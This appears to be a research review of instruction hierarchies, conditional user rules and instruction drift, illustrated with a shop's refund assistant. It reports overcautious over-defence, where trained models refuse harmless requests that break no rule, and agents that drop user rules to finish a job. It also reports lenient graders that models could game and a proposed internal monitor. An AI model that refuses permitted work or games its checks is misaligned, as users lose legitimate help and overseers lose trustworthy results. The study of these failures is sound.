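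About half of the 853 tasks were short programming problems with twelve style rules, such as whether to indent with two spaces or four. On average, six of those rules still applied after the conflicts were resolved. The rest used agent prompts from AGENTIF, with conflicting rules added. A model passed a task only if it followed every rule that still applied, and for the programming problems its code also had to work.

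Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the thirteen models, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. Models also fail long lists of rules that don't conflict, as older models did on the original AGENTIF prompts, so conflicts between ranks explain only part of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that errors in their test limit the highest attainable score to about 80%.

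Three versions of the programming tasks were designed to isolate the effect of the ranks. Each had the same number of rules left to follow after conflicts were resolved. The easiest had six ranks and no conflicts, and the hardest had twelve ranks and up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell in all but one of the steps from an easier version to a harder one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 24.1 points between the easiest and the hardest. Some of the loss may come from the longer list of instructions in the harder versions, although the model had to set aside all of the additional rules.

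Success with two levels doesn't carry over to this task, probably because a model can handle two levels with a simpler habit. Role markers look the same in every conversation a company trains on, so the model can learn to prefer whatever is in the system message. That shortcut doesn't work with numbered ranks, where the model has to work out which rules contradict each other and compare their numbers within each group. It should follow a rule ranked ninth if that rule conflicts only with rules ranked tenth and eleventh, but not a rule ranked second that conflicts with one ranked first.

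The models did not make these comparisons consistently. When the researchers replaced ranks with scores, so that the higher number won, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the programming tasks. They then shifted the scores by up to three points without changing their order, which should not have mattered. GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4% of the tasks, although some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

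Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with the scores above 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on two-level tests. The comparison is loose because GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-5.4 and those tests included tasks such as keeping the system prompt secret. In McCauley and colleagues' test, which allows a somewhat closer comparison, GPT-5.4 followed 98.3% of the developer's rules. If it followed each of six surviving rules at that rate, independently of the others, it would satisfy all six about 90% of the time. On the programming tasks it reached about 60% at best, and most failures there involved the code's style rather than whether it worked. A company that wants to give several departments their own rank should therefore resolve their conflicts in software before the prompt reaches the model.

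### Training models on conflicts

A model has to learn what a message's role means before the role can guide it. Guo and colleagues teach this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the successful ones more likely. Each task has an instruction from the higher authority, a blank for a message from the lower one, and a short program that checks whether the reply followed the higher instruction. A second model fills the blank with a conflicting request, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the result, so the conflicts get harder as the trained model improves.

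The instructions are easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing in a given data format, so a failure should mean that the model followed the wrong instruction, not that it couldn't do the task. The checking program tests only whether the higher-priority instruction was followed, so it remains valid whatever the second model writes.

The team trained GPT-5 mini in this way. On a separate set of conversations that human testers collected, its compliance in conflicts between developer and user rose from 83% to 95%. It rose by about as much for conflicts between system and user, but stayed at 86% for those between system and developer. Its average across 16 test sets rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Many of those tests were unlike the training tasks and needed an LLM judge, so the model had learned something more general than including "kiwi". However, the training also lowered the share of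 ordinary questions on which the model beat o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users like its style from 46% to 40%.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, argue that such training sets leave out an important type of conflict, between two goals. They divide a task into goals (what the model should accomplish) and constraints (limits on how it does so). "Summarize this paper" is a goal and "in exactly three bullets" is a constraint. They found that the datasets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had constraints that clashed with goals or with other constraints, but no goals that clashed with each other.

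In October 2026 they reported the results of adding the missing type to training. They wrote 9,544 pairs of instructions, where each instruction tells the model to process the other. For example, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Ordinary code carries out both operations to produce one right and one wrong reply for each pair, and training teaches the model to prefer the right one.

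A product like this is unrealistic, but the benefit extended to realistic conflicts in four other benchmarks, including IH-Benchmark. The researchers divided each model's performance under conflict by its performance on the same task without one. This ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. When they added the new pairs to part of NVIDIA's dataset, Qwen did 18.0 points better and Gemma 10.5 points better than with that part alone. The ratio can also rise because a model gets worse at the task without a conflict, but average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little (+1.7 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Gemma after training on the new pairs alone). Both models are small, and it isn't known whether frontier models would gain as much.

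### Obeying the developer too closely

Chen and colleagues suggest that their models learn to treat the higher instruction as a function and the lower one as the data it operates on. This is right when the two conflict, but wrong for most user-added rules, which the model should follow as instructions. The customer who wants only the status of her order, for example, isn't supplying data for the shop's rules to process. The model is trained to reject the user's instruction in all 9,544 pairs, so the training contains no example of a user instruction it should follow. The researchers found some ratios above 100%, meaning that a model did better on a task when someone was trying to interfere with it. They call this over-defence and conclude that training also needs examples without a conflict.

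Guo and colleagues included such examples from the start. In one, the system message contains the password "harmony" and a note that it is not confidential. A user then asks for the password in a way that sounds forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. GPT-5 mini passed 79% of these tests before training and all of them after.

They also trained a version without these examples. It followed the higher instruction slightly more often in conflicts (95.7% against 94.1%), but it averaged 83.1%, against 95.0%, on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Its helpfulness on sensitive but ordinary conversations was also lower, at 61.3% against 77.3%. A developer who looked only at conflicts would have chosen this version, and it would have refused customers' requests that broke no rule. In the shop, it might refuse the 80-dollar refund because the customer had mentioned 300 dollars.

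A model can also keep following a developer's instruction after the conversation shows that the instruction is based on a mistake. In an informal test in 2026, a system prompt described DeepSeek V4 Pro as a helper for young children, while the user talked about risk tolerance, maternity leave and a financial adviser. The model identified these as complex adult matters in its reasoning trace but kept explaining them in terms a child would understand. In another conversation, the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, and the model adapted to the actual user instead of following that description. The test shows that both reactions occur but not how often, because only seven such conversations ran to the end and the models playing the users often asked outright for explanations at a different level.

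The instruction hierarchy offers little help here because it ranks instructions, and "the user is a child" is a claim about the world, which a developer's authority doesn't make true. A sensible response would depend on what the developer wanted to achieve. Limits on violent or sexual content should probably stay in place, because the developer may want them for everyone and the model could be wrong about the user's age. But the model needn't keep using childish explanations, such as comparing a pension to a piggy bank, since they help neither the user nor the developer.

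### Does telling a model to respect the hierarchy help?

A developer can add a line such as "our instructions take priority over the user's". If the model then breaks fewer rules, it may have become better at telling conflicting requests from compatible ones, or it may be declining more requests of both kinds.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects for a related problem, the refusal of harmful requests. They gave 13 models the same requests under 24 types of system prompt, built from eight priorities and three levels of clarity. They counted the share of unsafe requests that a model refused, H, and the share of safe requests that it refused, F. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, turns these into two numbers. With z converting a rate into its position on a normal curve, they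 are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it is more likely to refuse requests of either kind.

Clearer prompts mainly made models more willing to refuse. Average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with explicit prompts that included a fallback rule for doubtful cases, while average d′ barely moved (2.36 to 2.41, a change that could be due to chance). These averages correspond to refusal rates rising from about 75% to 80% for unsafe requests and from about 4.6% to 5.8% for safe ones. The choice of priority also affected c much more than d′.

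One of the eight priorities was to follow system and developer instructions over those from users and tools. It raised the share of replies that put higher-level instructions first from 1.3% to 9.1%, according to an LLM judge. But the judge saw only the reply, so a model could get this label by saying it was respecting the hierarchy. The calculation of d′ and c covered harmful requests, not clashes between rules, and included only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It therefore supports only a cautious inference about the shop's case.

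The same doubt applies to the gain McCauley and colleagues found from stronger wording, since a model that declined more often would also have passed more of their tests of prohibitions. Guo and colleagues tried several additions around the model, including restating the hierarchy in the system prompt. Most made GPT-5 mini more reliable, but they did little for the version already trained on conflicts and sometimes made it worse.

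There is better evidence that training helps a model distinguish user requests that conflict with the developer's instructions from those that don't. On TensorTrust, a benchmark built from an online game about guarding a secret, GPT-5 mini followed the developer's instruction in 76% of conflicts with the user before training and 91% after. On a version where revealing the secret was allowed, its score fell from 91% to 90%. If training had only made the model more likely to refuse, that score would have fallen much more.

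The shop can run the same kind of comparison before it keeps a line about priority, using pairs of requests that differ only in whether they conflict with its rules. One pair could be refunds of 140 and 80 dollars under the customer's 300-dollar rule. If the line makes the assistant send both to a human, it has only made the assistant more cautious, and the staff will have more refunds to approve.

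## Can models carry out conditional rules that users add?

The customer's rule about order numbers is an easy conditional, because the assistant only has to spot an order number and keep its reply short. Users also add rules with amounts, exceptions and time limits. To follow one of these, a model has to:

1. notice that the rule applies to the current request,
2. test the condition,
3. choose the action that goes with the result,
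4. check whether an exception changes that choice,
5. stop applying the rule when its scope ends.

A wrong reply rarely shows which step failed. If the assistant pays a refund that it should have passed to someone else, it may have failed to recall the rule, misread the amount, or correctly compared the amount with the limit but then taken the wrong action.

### Three refunds

Suppose an employee on the shop's support desk uses the same assistant to process returns. The shop's instruction to send refunds over 100 dollars to a human is still in place. She adds, "from now on, refund damaged items yourself, up to 150 dollars".

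A customer wants a 120-dollar refund for a coat that doesn't fit. The employee's rule covers only damaged items, so the shop's instruction applies and the model should refer the request to a human. If the model pays the refund, it has made an error. It may have applied the 150-dollar limit but ignored the condition that the item be damaged.

If the 120-dollar coat had arrived torn, the condition would hold and the amount would be within her limit, so her rule would require the assistant to pay, while the shop's rule would require it to hand the case to a human. This is a conflict of authority. She works for the shop, but her message has the user role, so the developer's instruction takes precedence and the assistant should hand the case over. If the shop's programmers have written that support staff may set their own limits for damaged goods, the assistant should pay, and handing the case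 over would be an error. An observer who sees only a handover can't tell whether the model compared the two rules or failed to take hers into account.

If the torn coat cost 160 dollars, it is unclear how her rule applies. "Up to 150 dollars" could mean that the rule covers only refunds of 150 dollars or less, so this one goes to a human. It could also mean that the assistant refunds 150 dollars of the 160. If the shop's instruction takes priority, a human handles the refund on either reading. If staff may set limits, the model has to guess which reading she meant or ask her. A grader who considered only one reading would count the other as a model error. "Damaged" is also unclear, since she never said whether the customer's word is enough.

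### Working through a procedure

*LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can check conditions and follow the right branch in a single long procedure, where there is no question of whose instructions have authority. The researchers took 426 programs that solve contest problems and had a language model describe each one in plain English. They gave the tested model a description and some input data, and it had to work through the steps in text, without writing code or using tools. They ran the program to get the right answer.

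The average description had 662 words, and together the programs contained 2,253 conditional statements and 2,049 loops. The programs also kept counts, such as how often a certain branch ran, which the model had to report. A model was counted as following an instruction only if its result and its counts were right for every test input, with about seven inputs per instruction. Experts compared the descriptions with the programs and found 97% of the descriptions accurate, so faulty descriptions may explain up to about 3 percentage points of each model's failure rate.

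GPT-5 did best of the 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier. It followed 85.0% of the instructions, including 90.9% of the easy ones and 74.1% of the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 69.7%, GPT-4o 20.7% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.8%. Fifteen of the models followed fewer than 60%.

These scores understate how reliably the models would handle the shop's refunds, because one refund corresponds to one test input and each score requires all seven to be right. If failures on different inputs were independent, GPT-5's 85.0% would mean that it handled about 98% of single inputs correctly, and GPT-4o's 20.7% would mean about 80%. Failures probably cluster here as they do elsewhere, which would make the true rates somewhat lower. The procedures are also much longer than a rule about damaged coats. So the low scores don't show that GPT-4o would often fail to compare 120 with 100. But every model did worse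 on hard instructions than on easy ones, which shows that models become less reliable as instructions gain branches and counters.

Models often got the result right but the counts wrong. On hard instructions, GPT-4.1 mini produced the right result for every input 71.2% of the time, but the right counts only 49.6% of the time. It may have reached the answer another way, or followed the procedure and miscounted. The difference wouldn't matter for many refunds, but it would if the shop had to prove that the assistant checked the photo before it paid.

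Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help sort the errors into five types. Leaving out a required step and doing steps in the wrong order were uncommon, mostly under 10% each. The other types were executing the control flow wrongly (such as taking the wrong branch or repeating a loop too often), losing track of a value, and misunderstanding the instruction. Wrong control flow made up 53.5% of Gemma 3 27B's errors, and lost values made up 38.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The types overlap, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that models that fail usually make a mistake while testing a condition rather than omit the test.

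The researchers tested four models with and without thinking before the response, and thinking helped all four. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 43.9% to 69.7%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 36.6% to 56.1%, Qwen3-32B from 8.9% to 30.5% and Qwen3-8B from 7.8% to 22.8%. The size of the gain depended on how difficult the instruction was for the model. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 12.7 points on easy instructions and 37.9 on medium ones, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained most on the easy ones (30.3 points). Thinking therefore seems to help most with procedures that a model can't carry out without it but that aren't far beyond its ability. When Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only with thinking, it had either worked out the answer while thinking or written itself a detailed plan. These results are for long procedures and may not apply to simpler instructions such as word limits.

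### Rules that change other rules

The descriptions in LogicIF list the steps in order, so the model doesn't have to search for the rule that fits the case. In a company policy, an exception may appear far from the rule it changes. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such policies. It used 1,000 written conversations between a user and a chatbot on subjects such as privacy and fraud, each with a policy for the chatbot. The tested model had to list every rule the chatbot broke.

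Each policy comes in three versions. The simplest contains only base rules, which a model can judge one at a time, though about half concern things that didn't happen in the conversation. The next version adds exceptions, which can waive a base rule, and conditional rules, which can make one stricter. The hardest version keeps this structure but expresses it in invented terms that the policy defines.

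In one example, a chatbot advises a user with a deadline and an impatient editor on using a named person's social media posts. A base rule requires the chatbot to make clear that it is giving general information, not legal advice. An exception waives that rule when the user is under this kind of pressure, and instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until he has legal clearance. The chatbot does neither, so the right answer lists the exception as broken and leaves out the base rule.

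The table shows how often a model's list exactly matched the answer key. In the last row, GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered.

| | Base rules | With exceptions and conditional rules | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
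| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

All ten large general-purpose models scored lower with each added layer. An exact match is a strict standard, though, because each case had about six broken rules. In the simplest version, 10.3% of the rules in either GPT-5.5's lists or the answer key appeared in only one of the two. That share rose to 15.3% in the next version and 30.8% in the hardest.

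Exceptions can't account for all of the first drop, because the policy also became almost twice as long. In the last row of the table, GPT-5.5 received each rule together with the parts of the policy that affected it, and exceptions no longer lowered its score. This suggests that it could apply an exception when shown the right one, but had trouble finding which exceptions affected which rules across a long policy. The comparison isn't perfect, since judging one rule at a time also gives the model more computation per rule, and Zhang and colleagues left out refusals, which were more common with the full policy. But it supports an easy precaution, which is for the employee to state her exception for damaged items in the same sentence as the limit it changes, and for the shop to do the same in its prompt.

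With the relevant rules gathered, GPT-5.5 matched the key in 12.1% of cases with invented terms, about the same as with the full policy. Raising its reasoning effort from low to the highest setting did help, adding 14.5 points in these cases on a more lenient score, compared with 5.5 points for exceptions in ordinary language and little for base rules. Few shops write wholly in invented terms, but many have some terms of their own. If the employee had written "refund grade C returns up to 150 dollars", the model would have had to find and follow the shop's definition of grade C.

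Exceptions caused most of the errors in the middle version. Models often wrongly applied an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, and they overlooked context that ruled it out. The support assistant could make the same mistake with a customer who writes "the box was damaged but the coat is fine, it's just too small". In the hardest version, conditional rules caused more of the errors. GPT-5.5 sometimes listed the conditional rule as broken instead of using it to decide whether a base rule had been broken.

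Errors in the answer key may also lower the scores. Three language models voted on whether each rule was broken, and human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the sample they reviewed. The team removed disputed cases from that sample but did not review every case by hand. If 1% of the remaining labels were wrong, independently of each other, about 15% of the simplest policies and 25% of the middle ones would have a faulty key. Such errors could explain part of the decline from one version to the next. The tested models were also judging someone else's conversation, which isn't the same as obeying the policy in their own replies.

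### Looking inside the model

We can't tell from these scores whether a model tested the condition wrongly or tested it correctly and then took the wrong action. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for these two steps inside three small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. Their main rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number.

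A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer updates. Activation patching tests what this state contains at a given layer. The researchers run the model on one prompt and save its state at that layer. They then run it on a second prompt, replace the state at the same layer with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the answer changes, the saved state carried something that determines the answer.

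An ordinary pair of prompts wouldn't show whether the layer carried "the condition is false" or just the word "cat", since the two occur together. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore used four prompts, two of them with the rule's answers swapped.

| Prompt | Condition | Correct answer | Answer after copying into the base run, if the layer carries the condition | The same, if the layer carries the answer word |
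|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: normal rule, high number | true | dog | dog | dog |
| Normal rule, low number | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, high number | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, low number | false | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows are decisive. The prompt in the bottom row has the same correct answer as the base prompt. If copying its state into the base prompt changes the model's answer from "dog" to "cat", the layer must have carried the result of the test, which the model then converted into a word using the base prompt's rule.

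In Gemma 3 4B this happened at layers 20 to 22 of 34. Copying from the bottom-row prompt changed the answer at least 97% of the time, and copying from the swapped rule with a high number never did. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and from there on the state carried the answer word. The researchers repeated the experiment for each model in six languages, 18 combinations in all. A combination passed if, at the layer they selected, the bottom-row prompt changed the answer at least 60% of the time and the other swapped prompt changed it at most 20% of the time. They set these thresholds beforehand. Seventeen passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil narrowly failed because the bottom-row prompt changed the answer 57% of the time, but it passed at the layer where the signal was strongest.

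These models compute the result of the test separately, since the researchers could change it without affecting the rest of the rule. The researchers then looked for an equally general component that uses the result to pick the answer. They trained a method to find a small part of the internal state that switches the answer between "dog" and "cat". Changing that part switched the answer every time on new prompts with those words, but at most 1.3% of the time on a rule with "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, it still worked when they translated the rule into Tamil or Chinese and kept "dog" and "cat" as the answers. The part they found was therefore specific to those two words and was not a general mechanism for choosing a branch.

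They also trained on two pairs of words at once in Gemma 3 4B, because training on a single pair might not have required the method to find anything general. It still failed on "fox" and "owl". These searches could have missed a general component, for instance one spread over several layers. The evidence for a separate test is therefore much stronger than the evidence against a separate router.

One part of the experiment comes close to the shop's rule. When the researchers replaced the animals with "flag" and "approve" or "block" and "allow" in Gemma 3 4B, the test of the condition appeared in the same region. They suggest that a monitor could read the result of this test before the model acts and raise an alarm if the action doesn't match. For the torn coat, that would show whether the model classified the coat as undamaged or classified it as damaged and still took the wrong action.

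Such a monitor is still some way off. The largest of the three models has 12 billion parameters, and the conditions were simple, such as whether a number exceeds a threshold or a letter is a vowel. Deciding whether a coat is damaged takes more judgment. The models chose between fixed answer words, whereas a support assistant writes free text and calls tools. The researchers also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they learned how a model follows a conditional rule, but not where it goes wrong when it fails. A shop that rents its model also usually can't see the model's internal state.

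### How long a rule lasts

The employee began her rule with "from now on". If she had written "refund this one yourself", the permission would have ended with that customer. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a tool that has to separate lasting instructions from one-time ones. It picks out the lasting corrections in what users tell a coding agent, stores them, and applies them in later tasks.

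One of their examples is about dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a one-off constraint that the tool should discard once the agent has reorganized that code. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" is a lasting rule for one project. A temporary exception leaves a lasting rule in place. If a user who normally wants short answers writes "be detailed this time", the agent should write one long answer and then go back to short ones. "From now on, be more detailed" would replace the old rule.

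For the shop, this means that "refund this one up to 200 dollars, he's a regular" shouldn't raise the limit for the next customer. A model whose context includes the whole conversation has both the usual limit and this exception, and must work out from the wording which one still applies.

Models can carry out conditional rules well when the wording is clear. Zhou and colleagues wrote 192 instructions from 24 common corrections, phrasing each correction in eight ways that differed in how long and where it should apply. With Gemma 4 31B as the underlying model, the tool stored none of the 48 one-off instructions and 113 of the 120 lasting ones. It also held back all 24 instructions that didn't make clear when they should take effect. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it held back only 18 of those 24. The eight phrasings followed fixed patterns, so they were probably easier to classify than what people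 type in a hurry.

Picking the right rules gets harder as the library grows. With 47 rules in the library, the tool found 93.3% of those that applied to a task, and 84.8% of the rules it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. A long list of standing rules thus leads to missed rules and to rules applied outside their scope.

Models often fail to follow a rule even when it is in the prompt and applies to the task. Zhou and colleagues took 29 preferences that one programmer had repeatedly had to explain to coding agents, such as deleting temporary files before finishing, and tested six models on tasks where those preferences applied. The models satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any rules, 55.0% with the full list of rules in the prompt, and 54.0% with only the relevant rules. Since the shorter list didn't help, working out which rules applied was probably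 not the main problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't carry it out, or treated it as less important than finishing the job. Rewriting the rules with explicit criteria and checking the agent's work against them raised the figure to 70.1%. All 29 checks come from one person's history, so the rates may not hold for other users.

### Company policies and faulty answer keys

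A real company policy can require all five steps in one conversation. A well-known test of this is tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues presented in 2025. It gives an agent a company's written policy and a set of tools, and the agent has to deal with a simulated customer without breaking the policy. This test is closer to the shop's situation than a question about dogs and cats. But its designers have to decide what the policy requires in every case, and if they make a mistake, an agent that followed the policy can be marked as failing, or one that broke it as passing.

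Xiao and Cai audited nine other tests in which models apply written rules to cases (*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, November 2026). They found errors in the answer keys, the programs that generate them and the code that grades replies. In three of the tests, they corrected an error and regraded the same replies.

| Test | Correction | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
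| LegalBench tax amounts | Read decimal points and zeros properly | 8.3% → 94.8% | 9.4% → 90.6% | 8.3% → 91.7% |
| RuleArena tax | Apply a missing rule to the answer key | 69.7% → 74.7% | 80.3% → 87.0% | 65.0% → 73.3% |
| ConditionalQA | Count missing answers as wrong | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

The LegalBench grader deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Anyone who saw a score of 8% would probably suspect the grader. The error in RuleArena is more worrying because the scores looked plausible. The tax form requires taxpayers to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less, but the program behind the answer key left out that condition. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703, so a model that followed the rule was marked wrong.

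Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 correct answers. This turned 20 of GPT-6 Luna's 59 failures into successes, along with 25 of Gemma's 105 and 16 of Haiku's 91. One of Haiku's successes became a failure, because several mistakes had cancelled out. So roughly a sixth to a third of each model's reported failures were not failures to follow the policy. The gap between Haiku's and Gemma's failure counts shrank from 14 to 4.

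Other errors made models look better than they were. ConditionalQA's grader skipped any question for which it found no answer, so a model could raise its average by producing unreadable output. An office task in TheAgentCompany requires the agent to tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but the wrong verdict on the budget, and the grader gave those replies full marks. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allows at most one hour between appointments, but its grader accepted a two-hour gap because it applied a limit of 24 hours.

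Sometimes the policy doesn't determine the answer, as with the 160-dollar coat. RuleArena's airline task asks for the total cost of a trip, but the rules don't say which of a passenger's bags should receive the free allowance. In one case, the total is 1,019 or 949 dollars depending on the choice. The answer key has the lower figure, so a model that chose differently would fail without breaking any stated rule. Telling the model to find the lowest cost would remove the ambiguity but change the task, so researchers couldn't simply regrade the old replies.

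Xiao and Cai's audit gives no general correction for published failure rates. They chose tests whose materials they could inspect, looked closely only at selected cases in most of them, and didn't examine tau-bench, LogicIF or SafePyramid. Still, their results make small differences between models hard to trust on tests of this kind. A failure rate of 20% or 30% may include many defensible decisions, but it may also be too low, because lenient graders count some failures as passes.

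## Do instructions lose force as a conversation or task goes on?

Instruction drift is when a model follows an unchanged instruction less often as a conversation or task gets longer. For example, an employee might tell an assistant to apply a rule to every refund "from now on". The model can understand the rule and follow it for several replies, then stop.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed a way to measure how well a chatbot keeps following its system prompt as a conversation goes on. Two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might be "Always reply in French", while the other tells the bot to respond with lots of joy. After eight rounds, the researchers go back to each round, replace the other bot's message with a probe question (such as what to do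 in London as a tourist) and have the tested bot answer again. A short program scores each answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score is the estimated probability that the answer is in French. The probes don't change the original conversation, so a probe in round two can't affect round three.

"Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs" introduces a set of 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember. In 200 conversations between two chatbots with randomly paired prompts, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. Llama 2 also gradually adopted the other bot's instruction, which it could only pick up from that bot's replies. After repeating the test with no system prompt for the other bot, the researchers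 concluded that the other bot's prompt hadn't caused the drift.

Both models are now very old, so the eight rounds say little about how soon a current model drifts.

### Attention decay and split-softmax

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. To choose each new token (a word or part of a word), a model weighs all the tokens before it. Components called attention heads do this, and each head's weights add up to 1. If αᵢ is the weight on token i and the system prompt has n tokens, the prompt's share is

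π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ.

For one head of Llama 2 7B, tracked in 12 conversations, this share stayed almost level while the bot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. Under simple dilution, with the head spreading its weight evenly, the share would shrink with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

Li and colleagues argue that the other party's text weakens the instructions. They prove, for a simplified model, that the tokens a bot generates stay in roughly the same narrow region of its internal representations as its prompt, while outside text can widen that region. However, part of the argument treats the user's words as random, and real messages aren't. The measurements also show only that attention and compliance fell together, and they come from different models: attention was measured in one head of the 7B model, and compliance in the 70B model. Li and colleagues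 call attention decay a hypothesis.

Their remedy, split-softmax, forces the model to pay more attention to the prompt. It raises the prompt's share from π to πᵏ, where k is a number between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1:

- weights on the prompt are multiplied by πᵏ / π
- all other weights are multiplied by (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

If the prompt has 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to 20%. Each prompt token then gets five times as much attention as before, and each of the remaining tokens gets about a sixth less. The method needs no retraining.

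Split-softmax also makes the model worse at other things. Li and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in the middle of the conversations. The stronger the intervention, the more accuracy the model lost. The same was true of repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and of classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its prompt as either alternative, averaged over the conversation.

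The methods worked best at different points in the conversation, which matters for drift but doesn't show in the average. Split-softmax did better than repetition in the early turns but worse in the later ones. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and then became less effective. This comparison used only five system prompts. The shop can repeat a prompt, but it couldn't apply split-softmax to a rented model because it has no access to the attention weights.

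More attention to a prompt would probably strengthen the prompt's effect even if drift had another cause, so the success of split-softmax doesn't confirm that attention decay causes drift.

### When the instruction is far back

Suppose the shop's assistant breaks its 120-word limit in the thirtieth reply. The limit may be so far back in the context that it has lost influence. The model may be continuing a pattern set by earlier replies that were too long. Or the software may have replaced the start of the conversation with a summary that leaves out the limit. Each cause needs a different fix, although the customer sees the same long reply.

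Position matters as well as distance. *@skills* (2026) cites earlier research in which models attended less reliably to the middle of a long context than to its beginning and end. This would favour the shop's rules, which come at the start, over a rule the customer types in her tenth message of forty. The review also cites an average drop in performance of 39% when models do identical tasks over many turns instead of one, though that figure covers the whole task, not only compliance with instructions.

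*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's compliance with an instruction is affected by both the distance from the instruction and the pattern set by earlier replies. The researchers put an instruction in the first user message, such as "Respond in bullet points", and then added up to 49 turns of questions and answers or everyday dialogue. They edited all the assistant's replies to follow the instruction in one version, edited them all to break it in another, and left them unchanged in a third. They then made a new request and checked whether the model's reply followed the instruction. They used 28 instructions and four older open models, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

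All four models complied most when the earlier replies had followed the instruction and least when they had broken it. This made more difference than whether the instruction appeared once, in every user message or not at all. When the earlier replies complied, the two smaller models did about as well without the instruction as with it, so they must have been copying the pattern. A model that still keeps its replies short on the thirtieth turn may therefore be imitating its earlier short replies rather than following the instruction.

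A second experiment compares the two causes better. The researchers made every earlier reply comply except one, five turns before the test, and let the model write the replies between that one and the test. They then tried several ways of getting the model to comply again. The table shows how often Gemma 2 27B complied at the end.

| Response to a broken instruction | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
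|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.9% | 33.6% | 31.8% |
| Rewrite the bad reply so that it complies | 76.4% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| Repeat the instruction in the next message | 78.9% | 77.5% | 76.4% |
| Summarize the conversation and restate the instruction | 78.9% | 80.0% | 79.3% |

Once a single reply had gone wrong, distance from the instruction hurt this model's compliance more than the pattern of earlier replies did. At 50 turns, repeating the instruction close to the new request raised compliance to 76.4%, even with the bad reply left in place. Rewriting the bad reply but leaving the instruction far back raised it only to 40.0%. The model also did much worse in longer conversations even though they contained more good replies, so the pattern can't be the only cause.

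Nearly all of the decline came from style rules, such as using bullet points. Without correction, compliance with style rules fell from 84% at 10 turns to under 2% at 50. Compliance with the other rules, which included never using a certain word, fell only from 65% to 58%. Many replies would leave that word out anyway, so a reply can comply with such a rule even if the rule has no effect on it.

Gemma 7B did not drift like this. It complied 55.0% of the time at 10 turns and 57.5% at 50. Repeating the instruction raised its average compliance from 56.7% to 63.3%, a much smaller gain than Gemma 2 27B's. Even the 50-turn conversations were under 5,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. The instructions were also all in user messages, so we can't infer from these results how a 2026 model treats a developer message after 100,000 tokens.

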